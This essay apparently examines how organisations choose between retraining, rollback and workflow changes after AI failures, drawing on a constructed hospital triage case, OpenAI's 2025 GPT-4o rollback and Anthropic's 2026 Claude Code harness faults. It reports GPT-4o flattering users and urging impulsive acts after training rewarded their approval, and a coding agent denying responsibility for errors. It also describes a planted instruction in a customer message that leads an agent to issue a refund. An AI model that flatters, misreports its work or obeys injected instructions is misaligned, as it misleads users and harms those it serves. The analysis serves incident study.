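# How organisations decide whether to change an AI system or its workflow after a failure

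## What has to be decided when an AI system falls short

A hospital's artificial intelligence (AI) tool marks a head scan as urgent, a face-recognition program offers the police a match, a chatbot answers a question, and the software in a robotaxi selects a moment to pull out. Each of these is an AI-based proposal, meaning an output that a person or another system may act on. Some proposals are bad, and occasionally somebody notices and records one. The organisation then has to decide whether to change the model, change how it uses the model, or change neither. The organisation may be the developer, which built the system, the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, or both, as when an AI laboratory runs its own chatbot.

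The model is the trained algorithm, including the parameters set during training. The workflow is everything around the model that shapes its inputs and the use of its outputs, such as settings, software, instructions, human checks and rules of use. It includes some things that can seem like part of the model. For example, many models produce a score, and the threshold above which a score triggers an alert or an action belongs to the workflow because someone can move it without changing the model. The workflow also includes a language model's system prompt, which is the standing instructions it receives before the user's text, and its harness, which is the software around it that supplies context and carries out its actions.

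The organisation can:

- retrain the model on new or better-chosen data;
- recalibrate it, which means adjusting its scores to match observed outcomes without retraining;
- roll back to an earlier version of the model or of its settings;
- change the workflow, by moving a threshold, rewriting a prompt, redesigning a screen, adding a human check or tightening a rule of use;
- suspend the system, entirely or for one kind of case;
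- record the failure and change nothing.

Quality managers distinguish correction, which repairs the failure at hand, from corrective action, which removes its cause so that it does not recur. An organisation should nearly always correct the failure. Whether it should also attempt corrective action depends on the standard used to judge it a failure, whether it is one error or part of a pattern, where it arose, what each possible change would break, and who has the authority to make that change.

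### A constructed example

The hospital and numbers in this example are invented. A tool gives every head scan an urgency score from 0 to 100. Scans that score 60 or more go to the top of the radiologists' reading list, and the rest wait behind them in order of arrival. A patient has a scan at 22:10. A radiologist opens it nine hours later, at 07:10, and finds a bleed. The hospital treats the patient at once, which is correction. The right corrective action depends on facts that nobody has checked yet.

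Suppose the log shows a score of 91 at 22:12, but the list on the radiologist's screen did not refresh until morning. This is a workflow fault. The score was right, but the software between the model and the radiologist failed, so retraining the model would not fix the problem.

Suppose instead that the score was 22. This could be a model fault, but one low score isn't enough to tell, so the hospital has to count its misses. The maker's documentation gives a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the tool flags nine in ten real bleeds and misses one in ten even when it works as documented. If 200 patients with bleeds were scanned last quarter, the hospital should expect about 20 misses, and chance alone would put the number between roughly 12 and 28 in nineteen quarters out of twenty. If it recorded 23, the nine-hour scan is an expected miss. If it recorded 40, either the model is worse than documented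 or the images reaching it have changed, perhaps because the hospital bought a new scanner. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for a change, since a model's training, in the cases it receives or in how inputs relate to outcomes.

A score of 57 would be harder to interpret. Either a lower threshold or a better model would have caught the scan, and nothing in the log is grounds for singling out the threshold or the model as the true cause.

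The model's expected miss explains only why the scan was low on the list. The hospital could have prevented the nine-hour wait with a rule that moves any scan to the top after two hours.

### Failure by what standard, and how often

Real tools of this kind miss about one bleed in ten. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, pooled studies of commercial products and found a sensitivity of 89.9%. Sensitivity was 94.8% for bleeds within the brain tissue and 83.5% for subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and its outer covering, so the documented error rate depends on which kind of bleed the patient had. Human performance is a stricter standard. In emergency use at one centre, according to *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*,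 the software found 84% of bleeds and trainee radiologists found 96.4%. A miss can therefore be within the tool's specification and still be one that a trainee would probably have caught. If the tool only ranks scans, it may be fairer than either comparison to consider how long the patient would have waited without it.

If an organisation chooses its standard after a failure, it can choose whichever one suits it. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend that hospitals set acceptance criteria in advance, test each tool on local patients before it influences any decision, and reject any tool that doesn't meet the criteria.

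Counting errors matters because most errors in a working system are ordinary. *Understanding and managing variation* (Bowen and Neuhauser, 2013) defines common-cause variation as the random variation in a stable process, and special-cause variation as a deviation whose cause is not an intrinsic part of that process. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies both terms to AI, using the example of a model that forecasts blood pressure. If the maker specifies that forecasts will fall within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, the 5% that fall outside that range are common-cause error and acceptable. If the hospital adopts new treatment guidelines and the link between medication and later blood pressure changes, the extra error has a special cause. Hospitals can distinguish the two types of error with control charts, which plot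 a measure over time against limits.

Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* credits the statistician Walter Shewhart with identifying two opposite mistakes that come from confusing special causes with ordinary noise. One is to treat a special cause as ordinary noise and leave it alone. The other is to treat ordinary noise as a special cause and adjust the process, which the management theorist W. Edwards Deming called tampering. The Deming Institute describes his demonstration, in which a marble drops through a funnel towards a target. If someone shifts the funnel after every drop to cancel the last error, each result combines the new random error with the reverse of the previous one, which doubles the variance. Shraim had students run a similar experiment with a catapult. Distances varied most when the students adjusted the catapult to hit the target, and much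 less once the team had steadied it and agreed on one way of launching.

The catapult example also shows that common-cause error can justify changing the process. Reacting to individual shots had increased the students' ordinary error, but they reduced it by improving the whole process. The warning against tampering does not rule out repairing a one-off failure either. Feng and colleagues allow for special causes that affect a single observation, and a reading list that fails to refresh is a defect even if it has delayed only one scan so far.

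### Finding where the failure arose

Root-cause analysis is a structured search for the cause whose removal would stop a failure from recurring. Mahmood and colleagues list what can make a medical AI tool malfunction: shifts in the input data, failing or incompatible hardware, software bugs, and incomplete or incorrect records. Only some of these involve the model. The label on an incident report is a poor guide to the cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports to the US regulator about one blood-glucose monitor. Of 275 adverse events, 231 were labelled "malfunction", but many of the reports attributed the problem to the user, who in one case had used an expired cartridge of test strips.

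In a replay test, which is a more direct method, engineers rerun the failed case with one part changed and the rest held fixed. If the bad outcome goes away, that part made a difference. In the constructed hospital example, if the score was 91, engineers could keep it and replay the night with a list that refreshes. If the score was 22, they could leave the list alone and give the same scan to last year's version of the model. A score of 85 from the older version would suggest that the update lowered the score and make rollback a serious option.

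The test is harder to run on an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, because the same model may act differently on the same input. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and re-executes what follows, to find steps whose replacement turns failure into success. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids a full rerun, which may diverge later for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. It freezes everything up to a given decision, edits only the information in front of the model at that point, and compares outputs sampled with and without the edit.

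In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) measures the randomness. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the previous step's decision, although it is the obvious one to blame. Shah's program returns to a chosen step, has the model decide again, runs the task forward many times and compares how often it ends badly. It can also force a different action, replace the result a tool returned, edit the earlier context, or swap in another model from that step on. Editing the context tests part of the workflow and swapping the model tests the model, so the method can help an organisation choose which to change.

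Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so a harmless early step can seem to have contributed to the failure. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which redrawing the decision still clearly changes the result.

Some failures happen only when two things go wrong together, and adding up the effects of changing each one separately then overstates the effect of changing both. Shah built a test case that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The published figures imply that each step, when resampled, goes wrong with probability 0.3. Resampling one step while the other stays wrong therefore lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but resampling both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91, from 1 to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each step's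 contribution over all combinations of the other steps, and gets 0.44 and 0.45.

If the score was 22 and the list had no limit on how long a patient could wait, changing either one would have spared the patient the nine-hour wait. Splitting the blame evenly between them wouldn't help the hospital decide which to change, but comparing how much each change would cost and how quickly it could be made might.

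Replay has practical limits too. It needs a record of the exact input, settings and model version. Shah tested the method on synthetic cases with known answers, using mock tools, and left out real tools whose actions have side effects.

### What a fix can break

A successful replay shows that a change would have fixed one case, but not how it would affect the others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open-weight language models released between July 2023 and April 2025. In their five main pairs, the newer version was more accurate on average, by 4 to 20 percentage points. Each newer version still failed on some questions that the older one had got right, which they call negative flips. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved 121 to 296 of the problems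 analysed, depending on the pair, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. One remedy is to send the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model, but this also discards correct new answers. Of the three trials that Sheng and Lu describe in detail, one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

Workflow patches carry the same risk. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "prompt cascades", in which teams respond to each problem by adding a line to the system prompt ("do not promise refunds") until nobody can edit it safely. It proposes moving some of these constraints into fixed software checks or smaller prompts with their own tests. An instruction may also help one model and harm another. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two sizes of the same language model a human-written guide to spreadsheet work. The larger model's success rate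 rose from 27.7% to 48.3%, while the smaller one's fell from 19.0% to 9.7%. A deployer that swaps models can't assume that its old instructions still help.

Parts of a system also depend on one another. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) calls it a "self-defeating improvement" when a better component makes the whole system worse, and attributes this to entanglement between the parts. In a simple medical example, *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a Hamburg hospital's reading list with an AI model ranking the X-rays. They moved the threshold for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, to reduce the share of cases the model missed from 18% to 5%. This raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. When they moved the thresholds for the other findings in the same way, the longest wait for a patient with pneumothorax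 rose from 1,178 minutes to 1,293.

### Judging the whole ensemble

If the parts depend on one another this much, it may be a mistake to judge the model by itself, as McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*. They compare medical AI to drugs. A drug can cure, do nothing or kill depending on the dose, the schedule and the choice of patient, so a trial tests the drug together with the instructions for using it. They call this combination an intervention ensemble and argue that a medical AI model belongs to one too. The ensemble they propose for AI has six elements: the use case, the task and its intended outcome, the benchmarks for success, performance across groups of patients, the conditions and limits of use, and monitoring. On this view, an accurate model that doesn't benefit patients has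 not yet succeeded, and evidence about the model alone can't establish success.

Studies of radiology reading lists support McCradden and colleagues on the point that how a tool is built into the workflow can change its effect. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a tool that detected bleeds on head scans made no difference to waiting times when it only displayed a notification or a flag. Once its results changed the reading order, the scans it marked positive waited 12.0 minutes and the others 15.5. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies, which found that tools that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for passive notifications. But McCradden and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether using their framework improves anything.

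The natural reply is that good procedure cannot rescue a weak model. If a bleed scores 22, a perfectly run reading list will faithfully put it near the bottom. Baltruschat and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because they also simulated a cap on waiting time, which is purely a change of workflow:

| Reading list | Average wait, pneumothorax (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
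| Order of arrival, no AI | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI ranking | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI ranking with a cap on waiting | 38.5 | 979 |
| Ranking by a perfect model | 30.3 | 320 |

The cap undid about two-thirds of the harm that ranking had done to the unluckiest patient, and made the average only slightly worse. That patient was still worse off than with no AI, and far worse off than with a model that never missed a case. These are extremes from a simulation of about a million X-rays, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the reason behind them seems sound: a cap limits how long a missed case waits without identifying which of the waiting cases are urgent.

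The reply is a weaker objection to the ensemble argument than it may seem. McCradden and colleagues include the model's performance in what should be judged, so they can accept that a particular ensemble fails because its model is poor. Their argument is about what an organisation should measure. Deciding which part to repair is a separate step, and sometimes that part will be the model.

An ensemble seldom has a single owner. In the hypothetical hospital, the developer controls the model, another company may supply the reading-list software, and the head of radiology decides who reads scans at night. Mahmood and colleagues treat quality assurance as a responsibility shared by makers, regulators, hospitals and clinicians. The hospital can switch the tool off immediately but can't retrain it, and in regulated fields the law may forbid some changes and require others. Organisations can be tempted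 to choose a remedy they control, so a deployer writes another rule for its staff when the model is at fault, or a developer ships a new model when the problem is how people use the old one.

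## OpenAI withdraws a flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an explanation it had published a few days earlier. Because OpenAI both builds and runs ChatGPT, it was free to change the model, the workflow or both.

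### A new prompt, then an older model

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* for that Friday mention "subtle changes" to the way GPT-4o responds. Users complained almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The exchange is described in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

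OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. They had little reason to suspect ordinary variation, since many users had noticed the same change straight after an update. OpenAI had just replaced the model, whereas Anthropic's harness faults of 2026 would show that a sudden decline can also happen without a model change. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy before the failure.

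OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt came first because OpenAI could edit it quickly, without touching the model. Moving hundreds of millions of people to a different model is slower, and OpenAI said it spent the 24 hours keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. Changing the prompt was also the weaker remedy. System prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that later replaced GPT-4o. An instruction not to flatter has to counteract a tendency that training put into the model's parameters, whereas a rollback replaces those parameters. OpenAI could also roll back the update before anybody knew which part of it had caused the trouble.

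OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version, which its staff called HH, with an older one from late March, which they called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It kept GG but adjusted its system prompt.

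The rollback reversed the April update but didn't end ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters trace the trouble from March through the summer, so the April update, which was in use for less than a week, probably can't account for most of it.

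### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text. It fine-tunes this model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI's training system scores them and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

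The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI believed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a second training signal can weaken the first signal's influence, even if the first doesn't change. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering answer 5, while users' ratings score the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the frank answer. If the two signals count equally, the frank answer averages 6.5 and the flattering one 7, so training favours the flattering answer.

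OpenAI's two explanations differ in emphasis. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the post-mortem, it blamed a combination of changes and added that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account is closer to the first explanation. They report that the teams that examined HH found training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

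The right corrective action depends on which explanation is correct. If the ratings alone were at fault, giving them less weight might have been enough. If the fault appeared only when several changes were combined, testing each change separately would not have revealed it, and OpenAI would need to test every combined model for sycophancy. The company could have found out which by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, a slow and expensive kind of replay test. It mentioned no such experiment in its post-mortem, and it called its account an early assessment.

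It is also unclear how new the ratings signal was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's post-mortem, software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings for the first time after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first explanation had described these ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Willison had called that explanation "relatively thin" and thought the post-mortem much better, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

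### The decision to launch

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about HH's behaviour before launch. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. These results were also good. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

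The remaining evidence came from expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

How wrong the decision to launch was depends partly on what the testers had said. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing, but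 the launch would be harder to defend if the team had warned about sycophancy specifically.

I think the vague unease of a few specialist testers deserved more weight than their number suggested. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for launching anyway, since the A/B tests had measured what real users did, and a company that stopped every launch because a tester disliked the tone would release very little. But the evidence from users was less independent than it looked. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, which the A/B tests also measured, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would naturally do well in those tests. The offline evaluations did not share this problem, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Only the testers were examining the model in a way that could have revealed the fault.

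The public complaints were also unrepresentative. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have continued to like HH. That doesn't justify the decision, because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy whether or not people enjoyed it.

OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of its launch process. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have tested for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had really fixed ChatGPT.

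### Making behaviour a reason to block a launch

Before April 2025, OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. The company also measured hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress. After the rollback, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even if A/B tests looked good.

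This was the main corrective action, and it reversed the priority that had let HH through. OpenAI also said that it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

In making this promise, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who decides when they disagree with the quantitative results. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because experts are asked to catch faults that nobody has yet defined well enough to measure. But a manager who wanted to launch HH under the new rule could still have argued that "slightly off" was too weak a signal.

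A launch rule also does not make the next model less sycophantic. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and that fully solving it would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Whether the changes worked

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that in early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users.

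These large improvements over the version that OpenAI kept after the rollback are good evidence that changing the model helped. They are weaker evidence that the launch rule helped, because a better-trained model would have scored well whether or not anyone could block its launch. The tests also have a milder form of the problem with thumbs ratings. If OpenAI graded them the same way as the training responses, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises.

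According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October 2025, which cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. OpenAI also continued to add evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. By 2026, however, sycophancy had become harder to track in its reports. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's next default models, gives a sycophancy score in its safety chapter.

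Outside researchers have continued to measure sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. That result covers many models, so it can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's changes. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy tests, close to the best result of 26.2%, while the worst model failed 64.4%.

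*FIGS* also tried a workflow fix, a system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy. Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1%, so a prompt can have more effect than OpenAI's remark might suggest, at least with newer models. But on a separate set of conversations that tested for the opposite fault, which the paper calls the paternalism trap, Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A company that judged the prompt only by its sycophancy score would miss this increase.

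The public record can't show that the launch rule worked. The release notes list what OpenAI shipped, so a blocked launch wouldn't appear in them. They record no second rollback for sycophancy up to August 2026, but such rollbacks were rare before the rule too. In June 2025 OpenAI did withdraw a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more responses that triggered content flags. The checks before release had let that version through. In March 2026 the company also updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". This fault was much smaller than HH's and perhaps shouldn't block a launch, but users again met a behaviour problem before OpenAI fixed it.

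The clearest use of a blocking rule was in OpenAI's internal deployment of GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company required Astra-based models to go through blocking alignment evaluations, and then a period of restricted use, before its own staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI adopted these checks because of Astra's hacking abilities and capacity to act autonomously, so they are weak evidence of how it would now treat a model with an unpleasant personality.

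The commercial pressure behind the original decision continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

The August 2026 launch came closest to repeating the choice OpenAI had faced with HH. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. The fall was statistically significant and roughly tripled the share of replies that broke the policies. OpenAI launched Sol anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

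This decision was better supported than the one in April 2025. The online experiments measured bad responses directly rather than whether users were pleased, and Sol still did better on the offline test than the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that OpenAI had launched in May, which scored 83.9%. But dangerous conversations are rare, so an online experiment could easily miss a real increase. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2025 that this rarity makes problems such as emotional distress hard to measure. The offline result was also the kind of proxy measurement that OpenAI had promised to act on even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate why its offline and online results disagreed, as it had also promised when it launched GPT-5.5 Instant three months earlier.

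## Claude Code gets worse while the model stays the same

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code believed that its maker, Anthropic, had quietly given them a worse model. Claude Code is a coding agent made up of a Claude model and a harness that lets the model read, edit and run code, often over dozens of steps. From early March, users complained that it had become less intelligent, and later that it was forgetful and repetitive.

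OpenAI had needed to roll back a model to undo the damage to GPT-4o, but Anthropic traced the decline in Claude Code's quality to the harness. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, it attributed the problems to three changes, which had also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic said that it had fixed all the problems by 20 April and that they had not affected the API, through which other companies' software uses the same models.

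### Three changes meant to save time

Claude models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and an effort setting influences how much they write. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), the setting also affects how many files the model reads and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

In February, Anthropic had set the default effort to high for a new model, Opus 4.6. Some users found that it reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. When users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April. The changelog entry for that day, quoted in AI Tool Briefing's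 *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut*, lists only API-key, cloud-platform, Team and Enterprise users, so individual subscribers may have waited longer.

The second change introduced a bug. The harness sends the conversation so far with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing it again, but clears it after a period of inactivity, so resuming a long session is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a user who left a session of 900,000 tokens (fragments of words) idle for an hour could use a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

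On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the harness deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Suppose the model works out that it must not rename a function because another program depends on it. A few turns later that reasoning is gone, and the model renames the function. The deletions also caused more cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

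Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten its output through training, changes to the display and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Together with other prompt changes, this line made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. Anthropic had written the line while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it was also used with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

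Some users suspected that Anthropic's real motive was a shortage of computing power. The company told Axios that the effort change had nothing to do with a shortage (*Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). But it also acknowledged in a statement to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure (*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, 2026). Less reasoning, shorter requests and shorter answers all save computing power as well as time, so the changes alone don't show whether the users were right.

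### Why the diagnosis took weeks

From 26 March to 7 April, two faults were active at once and affected different people. A developer who had raised the effort setting by hand avoided the first but could trigger the second by resuming a session after a long break, such as lunch. Someone who had not raised the setting but finished every task in one sitting was affected only by the first. The combined complaints suggested a broad, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A control chart of all complaints would not have solved this problem, because unaffected sessions dilute the signal. Charting resumed sessions separately might have shown a jump on 26 March, but engineers had little reason to separate them before they suspected the cause.

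Anthropic's staff could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because many of them were not using the public builds of Claude Code. An internal experiment with message queuing made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by employees. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

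Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) disagreed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the post-mortem. He had 11 such sessions open as he wrote, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One developer's habits don't establish how common this is, but leaving an agent and coming back to it seems ordinary. A test suite that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger the bug.

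Anthropic did not need a similar investigation for the effort setting, because it knew what it had changed and had measured a small loss of quality. But it took five weeks to accept that users disliked the trade-off. Nolan reports that the company's early communications implied that users were largely to blame. As late as 16 April, six days after the fix for the deletion bug, Axios reported that Anthropic had answered questions about the complaints by pointing to Cherny's 6 March post about changing the effort level.

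### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks before launch and found no decline on the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, engineers used ablation, removing individual lines from the system prompt to measure what each contributed, and ran a broader set of evaluations. This took far fewer resources than the retraining OpenAI would have needed to isolate the cause of its sycophancy problem. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reverted the prompt.

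A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent solves 70% of 500 coding tasks. That score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 3, so a true drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 4,200 attempts on each side, the standard error of the difference falls to 1 point, and the same drop would be three times as large as the standard error.

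The opposite error is also possible, because a team that tests many lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or the margin of error. Chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed the same result. Removing the line had little downside beyond some extra verbosity, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

Ablation can miss the effect of duplicate instructions. If two lines both require brevity, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Duplication may have mattered here, since InfoQ describes a user who found brevity instructions in the prompt after the announced revert. The user's examples, such as "short and concise", differ from the limits Anthropic had quoted, so Anthropic could have removed the line it named and left older ones with a similar effect.

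The 3% figure covers only the word limit, which lasted four days. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the deletion bug, and said only that the loss from medium effort was slight. Users' estimates were much larger. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, but the results barely differ between models. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%.

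### What a user's logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD. According to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed a public complaint with Anthropic on 2 April. Ben Vanik, who worked on the analysis with her, supplied the logs, and Claude wrote the report. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Vanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

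The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik also wrote a script to catch phrases the agent used to stop early or deny responsibility for an error. The script triggered 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. Vanik wrote it in response to these incidents, however, so it may have caught nothing earlier partly because it was not yet in use.

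Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code got worse during this period, and lower effort could well have made the agent read fewer files. But the dates of the three changes don't match the fall in the ratio well. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of the logs, and the word limit came after the logs ended.

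The model may also have changed in February. Cherny (2026), in a discussion of *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, dated the launch of Opus 4.6 to 9 February. Opus 4.6 came with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how much to reason on each turn. If Vanik's team switched at launch, their comparison covers two models, and users who blamed the model may have been partly right about the February decline.

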